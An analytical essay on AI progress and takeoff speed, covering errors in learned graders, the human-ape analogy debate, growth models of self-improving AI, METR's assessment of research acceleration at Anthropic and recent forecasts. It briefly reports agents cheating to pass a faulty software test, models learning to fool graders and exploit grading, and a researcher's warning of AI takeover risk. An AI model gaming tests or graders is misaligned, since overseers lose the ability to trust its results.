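People can reward only what they recognise as good. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, so they would probably have marked down the correct answer, that bacteria cause most ulcers. A model trained on their ratings would have learned to give the accepted explanation more clearly.

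A learned grader can score millions of answers, but it learns the raters' opinions and makes mistakes of its own. Training then makes a model more likely to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including bad answers that look good. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are bad but the grader accepts them, and it judges all the others correctly. If training removes every attempt the grader rejects and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the share of bad answers that remains depends on how often the model was already succeeding.

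| Attempts that really succeeded before training | Attempts the grader approves after training | Attempts that really succeed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 67% |
| 1% | 100% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% |

Training helps in every case, but the grader's approval becomes less informative as the task gets harder. A grader that is adequate for routine work can therefore be nearly useless on the hardest tasks, where real successes are rare. In practice the outcome could be worse, because a model may learn to fool the grader more easily than it learns to do the task. Vaid's agents did something similar when they cheated to pass a faulty software test.

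Simulations depend on what their builders know or on the data they learn from. If nobody knows that a chemical damages the liver, a simulated patient may take it without harm. But a simulation based on measurements doesn't have to reflect human opinions. The programs Claude used to predict binding are based on measurements. Shanehsazzadeh tested them on 3,532 earlier designs, of which 391 had bound. The best combination scored 0.66 on a measure of how well it ranked binders above the rest, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.11.

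Even good predictors can fail consistently on some kinds of cases. None of Claude's designs for a target called MBP bound to it, although Claude had screened candidates for every target before choosing which to send. Occasional real tests are the best protection against this, because a small sample is enough to show that a grader or simulator is approving too many failures.

### A lasting limit or a delay

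One view is that the pace of experiments sets a lasting limit on progress. Suppose a treatment takes two years of design and analysis and eight years of experiments and clinical trials. An AI that did all the design and analysis instantly would save only two years. The protein results partly fit this view. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that laboratory testing still takes weeks, and binding is the easiest question a drug developer has to answer.

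The other view is that AI needs only better simulations, and for skills learned in fields where answers are easy to check to carry over to the rest. Better predictions can make a trial more likely to succeed, even if they don't make it shorter. If half of all drug candidates worked instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Better prediction has already raised the success rate of binder designs. According to Shanehsazzadeh, early projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find some that worked, while recent methods need only tens to hundreds. Biohub, a research organisation, says it typically takes three to four years to develop a binder into a candidate for preclinical work. It says its prediction model can move much of the early search onto computers and produce designs in days.

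There is some evidence that skills carry over. GPT-6.2 designed working protein shapes without a specialised model to generate them. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's latest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% on a computer-scored design test, though no laboratory has confirmed that result. But general ability doesn't carry over evenly. Faisal reports that OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 out of 1 at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, compared with 0.93 for a specialised program.

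In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company says that a year earlier he suspected language models were the wrong tool, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. Their success with open mathematics problems changed his mind. The tournament results support his new view up to the level of expert groups, but nobody has yet shown that the same skills take forecasting well beyond that level.

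Which view is right probably depends on whether a field can produce enough real results to train a good simulator. Laboratories can test thousands of proteins in the same way within weeks, so the gap for protein binding looks temporary and is already closing. No comparable simulator of national policy is in sight, because there are only about 200 countries, each with its own history, and a 30-year forecast takes 30 years to score. Medicine falls in between, because cells and tissues can provide data quickly but long-term effects in people take years to observe.

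Even where experiments stay slow or costly, an AI that needed half as many as people do to reach each result would advance twice as fast, if experiments were the only limit on both.

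## What the rise of humans implies about the speed of AI takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, so people estimating its speed have often looked to the rise of humans from apes. Human brains are about three times the size of those of other great apes and work in much the same way. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split only about 6 million years ago, yet there are now about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

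Eliezer Yudkowsky and others conclude that a modest change to a mind can enormously increase its abilities. AI developers can triple the size of a model much faster than evolution tripled the size of a brain, so a similar leap might come with little warning. Critics have attacked both of this argument's assumptions: that the human leap came from the brain itself, and that AI development resembles evolution closely enough to repeat it.

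### What evolution was selecting for

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes at length a 2018 blog post in which Paul Christiano questioned the analogy between AI development and evolution. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology or building up culture, so evolution hardly selected for those abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved them might have been possible long before those changes spread. Evolution doesn't favor traits because they will help distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot.

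Abilities that a process selects for tend to improve steadily, while those it ignores can jump once they start to matter. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagined studying physics for years and then learning abstract algebra unusually fast because his research required it. Someone who tracked only his algebra would see a sudden leap, although his physics had improved steadily. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow without a similar leap. Ngo still describes the takeoff Christiano expects as much faster than any mainstream forecast.

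Ngo has two main doubts about this reply. First, researchers sometimes neglect a simple, powerful idea for years, as they did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. If computers become much faster in the meantime, the idea may bring a larger jump when someone uses it. Second, developers can't always train for what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped other abilities would follow, so the training selected for something other than usefulness, as evolution did.

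Shah answered that people still judge the finished systems by how useful they are. That is a good reason to expect steady progress in abilities that developers regularly test, but a weaker reason to expect it in abilities they don't test. For example, Anthropic's model Fable could solve five of OpenAI's ten August problems before anyone asked it to.

Ngo also considers that culture might become useful quite suddenly. If learners copy a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts 1/(1 − p) generations on average, counting the inventor's.

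| Chance of copying the skill correctly | Average number of generations it lasts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Raising the accuracy of copying from 50% to 55% makes a skill last less than a quarter of a generation longer on average, while raising it from 90% to 95% makes it last ten generations longer. A species that slowly became better at copying would therefore gain little from culture for a long time and then a great deal. But as one commenter told Ngo, some skills are easier to copy than others. A species might reliably pass on how to catch fish long before it could pass on how to build houses, so its total number of skills could still grow gradually. Ngo agreed this was a good point but thought accuracy matters more when some skills depend on others.

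### What young children do better than apes

Another explanation of the human leap is that people became powerful mainly through culture, by learning from one another. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same tests. The children could talk but had not started school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world and six dealing with others. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

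| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Understanding what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Solving a problem after watching the solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at physical tasks but far better at learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues think this early social ability lets children absorb their group's knowledge, and that much of adults' ability comes from that knowledge.

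The comparison doesn't show that human and chimpanzee brains would be equally capable without culture. The children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. In some other studies children beat chimpanzees at physical tasks, according to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* (2020). Scores on such tests are also a poor guide to brain size, since *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens, whose brains are much smaller, perform similarly to great apes.

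Apes can learn from others to some extent. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports that chimpanzees learned a skill from others that they had failed to invent. But in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023), four captive chimpanzees did not learn to make and use these tools under any of six social learning conditions. The human advantage in social learning therefore looks like a large difference of degree.

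The timing of the human leap also suggests that culture mattered. Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Until then, people with brains about the size of ours lived by hunting and gathering. Their brains may have kept changing in ways that skulls don't show, but the later rise of cities and science was much too fast for genes to explain most of it.

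### Pope's argument that the leap won't repeat

Quintin Pope argued in a prize-winning 2023 essay that culture caused the human leap, and that this makes a similar leap in AI unlikely. In his account, almost everything other animals learn is lost when they die, and only their genes carry improvements forward. Once people could pass on even a small part of what they had learned, each generation could build on the last.

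Pope estimated that cultural evolution is roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He assumed that a brain updates what it has learned twice a second, or about 1.26 billion times in a 20-year generation. If one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters lasting culture, that is equivalent to 126,000 updates per generation, while natural selection makes one.

The calculation assumes that one update in one brain is worth at least as much as a round of natural selection across a whole population. The share of updates that enters culture is also a guess. If it were one in a million, culture would be about 1,300 times as fast as genes, and if it were one in a billion, culture would be barely faster. People also learn much that their neighbours already know or that has no lasting use, such as where they left their keys. The estimate therefore shows only that a large gap in speed is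 plausible.

According to Pope, AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers spend most of their training budget on one large model and keep what it learns, instead of training millions of small models and deleting them. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one. Reusing that earlier work would therefore help a little, but far less than culture helped humans.

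Language models also had an enormous written culture to learn from at the start. Apes had little culture to learn from, so they had little to gain from becoming better learners, and without better learners, little culture could build up.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI speeds up AI research or gathers its own training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of humans, and thinks developers can study both in advance.

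Pope's argument fits pretraining better than it fits the AI agents of 2026. The OpenAI agents that shared a wiki lost whatever they had not written down, much like the animals in his account. Developers can recover some of this learning by training new models on earlier models' work, as OpenAI does, so the gain still available from preserving what agents learn is probably far smaller than the one culture gave humans. But a reliable way to keep what every agent learns could still speed up progress noticeably.

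### Do we know why humans took off?

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit rejects Pope's account of evolution. He points out that animals have many ways to pass on what they gain during their lives. Young animals imitate their parents, a mother's condition affects her offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in certain brain areas respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys could copy a great deal. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that evolution left most of the benefit unused.

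Pope replied that these other channels already carry about as much as they can. A lioness who teaches her cubs to hunt gives them a head start, but they teach their own cubs roughly the same thing, so the head start doesn't grow. Human culture accumulates because each generation can add to what it received. *The transition from animal to human culture* (2023) supports this distinction, reporting that animal traditions can spread and persist but generally don't improve. Homing pigeons' routes are a partial exception.

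Kulveit doubts that the channels are full. He thinks animals could pass on more but would gain too little from it, so something else must have raised the benefit for humans. His candidates include language, living peacefully in larger groups, and competition to outwit one another. Fire may also have mattered, because cooking reduces the energy needed for digestion. People's unusual talent for learning from others could be a result of culture instead of its original cause. Similarly, Chihuahuas are gentler than wolves, but this doesn't show that their wild ancestors were unusually gentle.

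Some of these causes would produce a more sudden change than others. Kulveit imagines a magic spell that makes anyone who repeats it exactly 50% fitter. The spell is only 128 bits long, or about 16 typed characters, so human ancestors might have been able to copy it long before anyone discovered it. He suggests that language might have acted like a modem, which suddenly lets an old telephone line carry much more data.

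Culture might also have spread like an epidemic. A custom that starts with 100 people will almost certainly have died out after 50 generations if each person who knows it passes it on to 0.9 people on average, but about 11,700 people will know it by then if the average is 1.1.

Pope has the better argument about animals, because their traditions clearly don't build up as human culture does. The chimpanzees' low scores after watching demonstrations also count against the idea that apes had all the copying ability they needed. But this doesn't explain why human culture began to build up, which Pope says was not his aim. He regards the vast store of learning that used to be lost with each generation as necessary for the human leap, but not sufficient. Kulveit is right that other causes may have contributed, and that some of them could have a sudden equivalent in AI.

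### When learning feeds on itself

Some people conclude, contrary to Pope, that culture makes a leap in AI more likely. They rely on the simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues ran for 200,000 generations. In the simulation, larger brains have drawbacks but can hold more knowledge, which helps individuals survive and lets their group grow. A larger, more knowledgeable group gives learners more to copy. This favours better copiers with larger brains, who can hold even more knowledge.

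This loop started only under narrow conditions. Besides copying very accurately, the simulated animals needed ancestors who were good at learning things on their own, because otherwise there was nothing worth copying. Knowledge also had to improve survival enough to outweigh the disadvantages of a larger brain. If the most knowledgeable individuals had too large a share of the offspring, the population lost the variety it needed and was more likely to die out. Under most conditions, the animals kept learning mainly by themselves.

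The simulation weakens Christiano's reply, because a runaway loop could begin even though selection favoured knowledge throughout. Progress in AI may therefore not be steady even if developers constantly pursue usefulness. On this view, a similar loop could start once AI systems are good enough at learning from one another.

But AI has developed in almost the opposite order. The simulated animals had to build up knowledge on their own before copying became useful, while language models first absorbed human knowledge and then learned by trial and error. The models therefore never had the shortage of knowledge that kept most simulated species from starting the loop. A different loop could still develop in AI, since better models can produce knowledge that helps train even better ones, but we can't infer its speed from a simulation of brain growth.

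Separate simulations in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also found that a runaway loop between brains and culture was plausible in human evolution. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023) describes work by Denton and colleagues suggesting that several barriers keep culture from accumulating, which may explain why only humans have so much of it. If so, a species could overcome most of the barriers gradually and still appear to leap when it passed the last one.

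### A threshold of judgement

Another argument for a leap is that a system better at telling good ideas from bad ones would start benefiting from all of its reading at about the same time. GPT-3's training text included excellent books, but the model was poor at telling which ideas to trust and didn't use a book about biased thinking to correct its own answers. Supporters of this argument therefore expect the culture overhang to contribute to a sudden leap, while others expect the overhang to run out.

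One thought experiment involves copying a 12-year-old's mind into a computer and giving the copies the whole internet and 1,000 years to study it. The copies might achieve little, because they would not know what to trust or how to divide the work. Copies of the same person at 19 would have a better chance, because better judgement helps people choose what to learn next, which improves their judgement further.

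The change could be sudden. Suppose one in ten ideas on a subject is sound, and a project succeeds only if all ten of the ideas it combines are sound. A system judges each idea independently and uses ten that it accepts.

| Ideas the system judges correctly | Accepted ideas that are sound | Chance that all ten are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 1 in 130,000 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 95% | 68% | 2% |
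| 99% | 92% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Improving from 90% to 99% takes the system from almost certain failure to a fair chance of success. But a project that needed only two sound ideas would already succeed a quarter of the time at 90%. Because real projects vary in difficulty, overall progress would be smoother than the table suggests. Developers can also use one model to select or write training text for the next, so some of the gain would come earlier.

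The sudden run of mathematical discoveries in 2026 looks somewhat like a threshold. But by then AI systems were only about as good at forecasting as groups of experts, so if there are thresholds, AI seems to reach them at different times in different fields.

### Which inferences survive

The gap between humans and apes is weak evidence that a slightly larger or better model will suddenly become vastly more capable. Much of that gap seems to come from accumulated culture, which language models begin to absorb as soon as their training starts.

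Pope is right that AI trained on human culture can't repeat the gain humans made when they first began to accumulate culture. But nobody understands the human leap well enough to support his broader conclusion that human evolution gives us no reason to expect a leap in AI. Christiano's reply is still a good reason to expect fairly steady progress in whatever developers measure and train for, unless a feedback loop starts.

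Such a loop would still be possible even if the cultural explanation of human brain growth is wrong. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) identifies the main rival explanation as competition to outwit others, which is also a runaway process. Human evolution is therefore reasonable evidence that improvements in learning can lead to further improvements, but very poor evidence of how fast this would happen in AI, because humans are the only known case and a human generation takes decades, while developers can train a new model in months. Pope's figure of 100,000 compares human culture with genes, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI will speed up. A useful estimate has to be based on how much AI systems actually help build their successors.

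## How forecasts of takeoff change with the answer

If AI slows down once it has absorbed what people know, decades could pass between roughly human-level AI and far superhuman AI. If AI keeps getting better at improving AI, the same transition could take about a year. The arguments so far point to three possible paths.

| Path | What happens past the human frontier | Rough length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
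| Fast catch-up, then slow progress | Discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them | Decades |
| Fast progress only in checkable fields | AI pulls far ahead in mathematics and programming, while medicine and policy wait for real-world results | A few years in some fields, decades in others |
| Continued or rising speed everywhere | Better AI does better research, including research on AI | One year to several years |

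Suppose that on the day human-level AI arrives, researchers start a two-year study of how to supervise it. On the slow path, their results would still apply to the best systems when the study ended, but on the fastest path, AI would have far surpassed human level a year earlier.

Fast progress only in checkable fields might not last as a separate path, because AI research is partly a checkable field. Developers can find out within hours whether a code change makes training faster, but they may need months to find out whether a new training method improves a model's judgement. If half of a team's work is of the slow kind and AI can't speed it up, the team would only double its output even if AI did the other half instantly. If the slow part were a tenth of the work, the team could speed up tenfold.

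### How AI could speed up its own progress

Forecasters often describe AI improving AI with a model from the economics of growth:

g = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the capability of AI, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as AI gets better. λ and β mean different things in Henrich's and Mesoudi's models. With λ at 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 52%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for computers.

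Once AI does most of the research, better AI means more research effort. If R grows in proportion to A, which is the simplest assumption, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up whenever λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, doubling A raises the growth rate by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2). With β at 0.8 instead, doubling A lowers the growth rate by about 13% (a factor of 2^(−0.2)).

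These small percentages add up. The table shows A over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, assuming that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +15% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | None | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | −13% | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | −34% | 42 years | 122 years |

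In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that A would become infinite in less than eight years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would eventually have to slow progress.

The slowdown prediction means that β is small below the human frontier, because the knowledge already exists, and large past it, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If β jumped to 1.2 at the frontier, AI would advance quickly to human level and then take more than a century to complete the next ten doublings.

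Running out of ready-made knowledge could also reduce k without changing β. If the growth rate fell to a quarter of its earlier value at the human frontier but β stayed at 0.4, growth would return to its old rate over the next ten doublings. AI progress would slow there, as the culture overhang argument predicts, but only for a few years.

The starting speed matters as much as the exponents. If the first doubling took two months instead of a year, all ten doublings would take about a year if β is 0.4 and a little over three years if β is 0.8. Someone who expects strongly diminishing returns can therefore still expect a short takeoff.

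A burst of progress doesn't show which case we are in. If AI raised research effort tenfold and effort then stopped growing, the growth rate would at first be about four times as high. This advantage would wear off after five doublings of A if β is 0.4, or after two and a half if β is 0.8. To tell a temporary boost from the start of a takeoff, we need to know whether research effort keeps growing fast enough to make up for problems getting harder.

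### Has AI research already sped up?

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

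| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have helped estimate β.

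In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025, and each company sped up only once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because in 2024 they weren't good enough to help much.

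This is a plausible reading of the public data, and if it is right, the speed-up was a one-off. However, METR saw a good deal of private evidence about the cause and reached a different conclusion. Its view deserves some weight even though it can't publish its reasons. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that METR's chart fits quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

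If AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power grows no faster than before, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.
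2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If both matter equally, λ for researchers' work is 0.5, so their work has to speed up by the square of the gain in software. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she gets a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Sustaining the new pace for several months therefore takes still more work, which brings her to a factor of about 10.

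Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. It depends heavily on the second step, where a factor of 3 or 4 would be enough if λ for researchers' work were 0.8 instead of 0.5.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with how much people still do, because work still done at human speed could make up at most a tenth of the original work. Yet Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. So either the remaining human work has become very quick, or some of the speed-up has another cause.

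### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

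On 10 November, in an amended S-1 filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

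However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements differ in emphasis but could both be true. In the growth model, improvements get harder to find, so research effort has to keep rising just to hold the growth rate steady. AI could supply much of that extra effort without making progress faster.

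OpenAI falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The company says agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run. People still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

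The company's November figures show that its agents perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. Within a single company, this resembles the path where progress is fast in checkable fields. But coding is supposed to be one of the easier things to check, so difficulty in checking can't be the only thing holding the agents back.

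### From *AI 2027* to the latest takeoff models

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known scenario of a fast takeoff. In it, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

Several of them now work on the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI speeding up its own research. They forecast when AI will reach three milestones:

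- **Automated Coder:** a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task.

The forecasts have moved a lot within a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at November 2027. Even people who work with the same model disagree a great deal. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would not arrive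 until after October 2070.

Their favourite method in August was to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. He assumed that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he also considered other methods.

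METR's report then sharply changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The table shows several of their methods.

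| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

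The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent speed-up is a one-off, as nostalgebraist suggests, extending the trend will give dates that are too early.

The last method also selects an unusually aggressive set of simulations, because it keeps only those that match a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. If METR's estimate is too high, or the model is wrong in some other way, these simulations will be misleading. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know why their model missed the acceleration. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later.

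The forecast also depends on how the model treats training. Since a change in August, a software improvement takes effect only after someone trains a new AI model with it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists this retraining among the main possible bottlenecks, along with expensive experiments and diminishing returns, but argues that none of them is decisive. METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic either, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the company redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

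### How accurate forecasters have been

The best-known fast forecasts somewhat overestimated progress in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At the 65% pace, the takeoff that the scenario described for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

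AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. By August, one sign of it would have been AI succeeding at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) concluded that this had not happened. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, which was faster than the historical figure of about 210 days, but not dramatically so.

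Forecasts then erred in the other direction. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report, so the result should not have been a complete surprise.

Forecasts of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were further off. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected a resolution in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the proof appeared. Many of them don't keep their predictions up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but not close to 2026. Claude did no better when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within about 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

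Forecasters may also have overreacted afterwards. Within about a week, the estimated chance on prediction markets that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

According to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Cotra came third among more than 400 people in a survey of forecasts about AI in 2025. She thinks if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her record is a reason to take that seriously, but predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is quite different from predicting the outcome of a feedback loop that nobody has seen before.

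Forecasters have predicted some dates too early and others too late, so we can't improve their forecasts just by moving every date in the same direction. The errors are large enough to suggest much more uncertainty than a single median date conveys.

### Christiano's three years and Naam's twelve minutes

Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

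This is consistent with his 2018 argument that AI would probably improve steadily, because steady progress can still be very fast. A takeover wouldn't require AI to be far superhuman at everything. A system that was excellent at programming and breaking into computers could be dangerous while still unremarkable at designing drugs.

The writer Ramez Naam expects much slower change. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real work inside those companies. Naam measures tasks by how long they would take a person, and looks at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extending benchmark trends to the best models of 1 September gives almost 27 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes).

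Some of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam compares the same models, the benchmark estimates are still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

An 80% success rate is a demanding standard for real work, because some tasks are badly specified or turn out to be impossible. If a quarter of a company's tasks were like that, even a perfect worker would fall short of 80%, however long the tasks were. OpenAI's agents look much better against a lower standard, since they complete nearly half of the tasks that take people two to four hours.

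Naam is still right that benchmark scores can exaggerate how much AI adds to research effort, which in the growth model means useful work on real problems. But his data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's finding is about Anthropic, which has published much less about its agents' everyday work. AI may therefore be speeding up research a great deal at one company and only modestly at the others.
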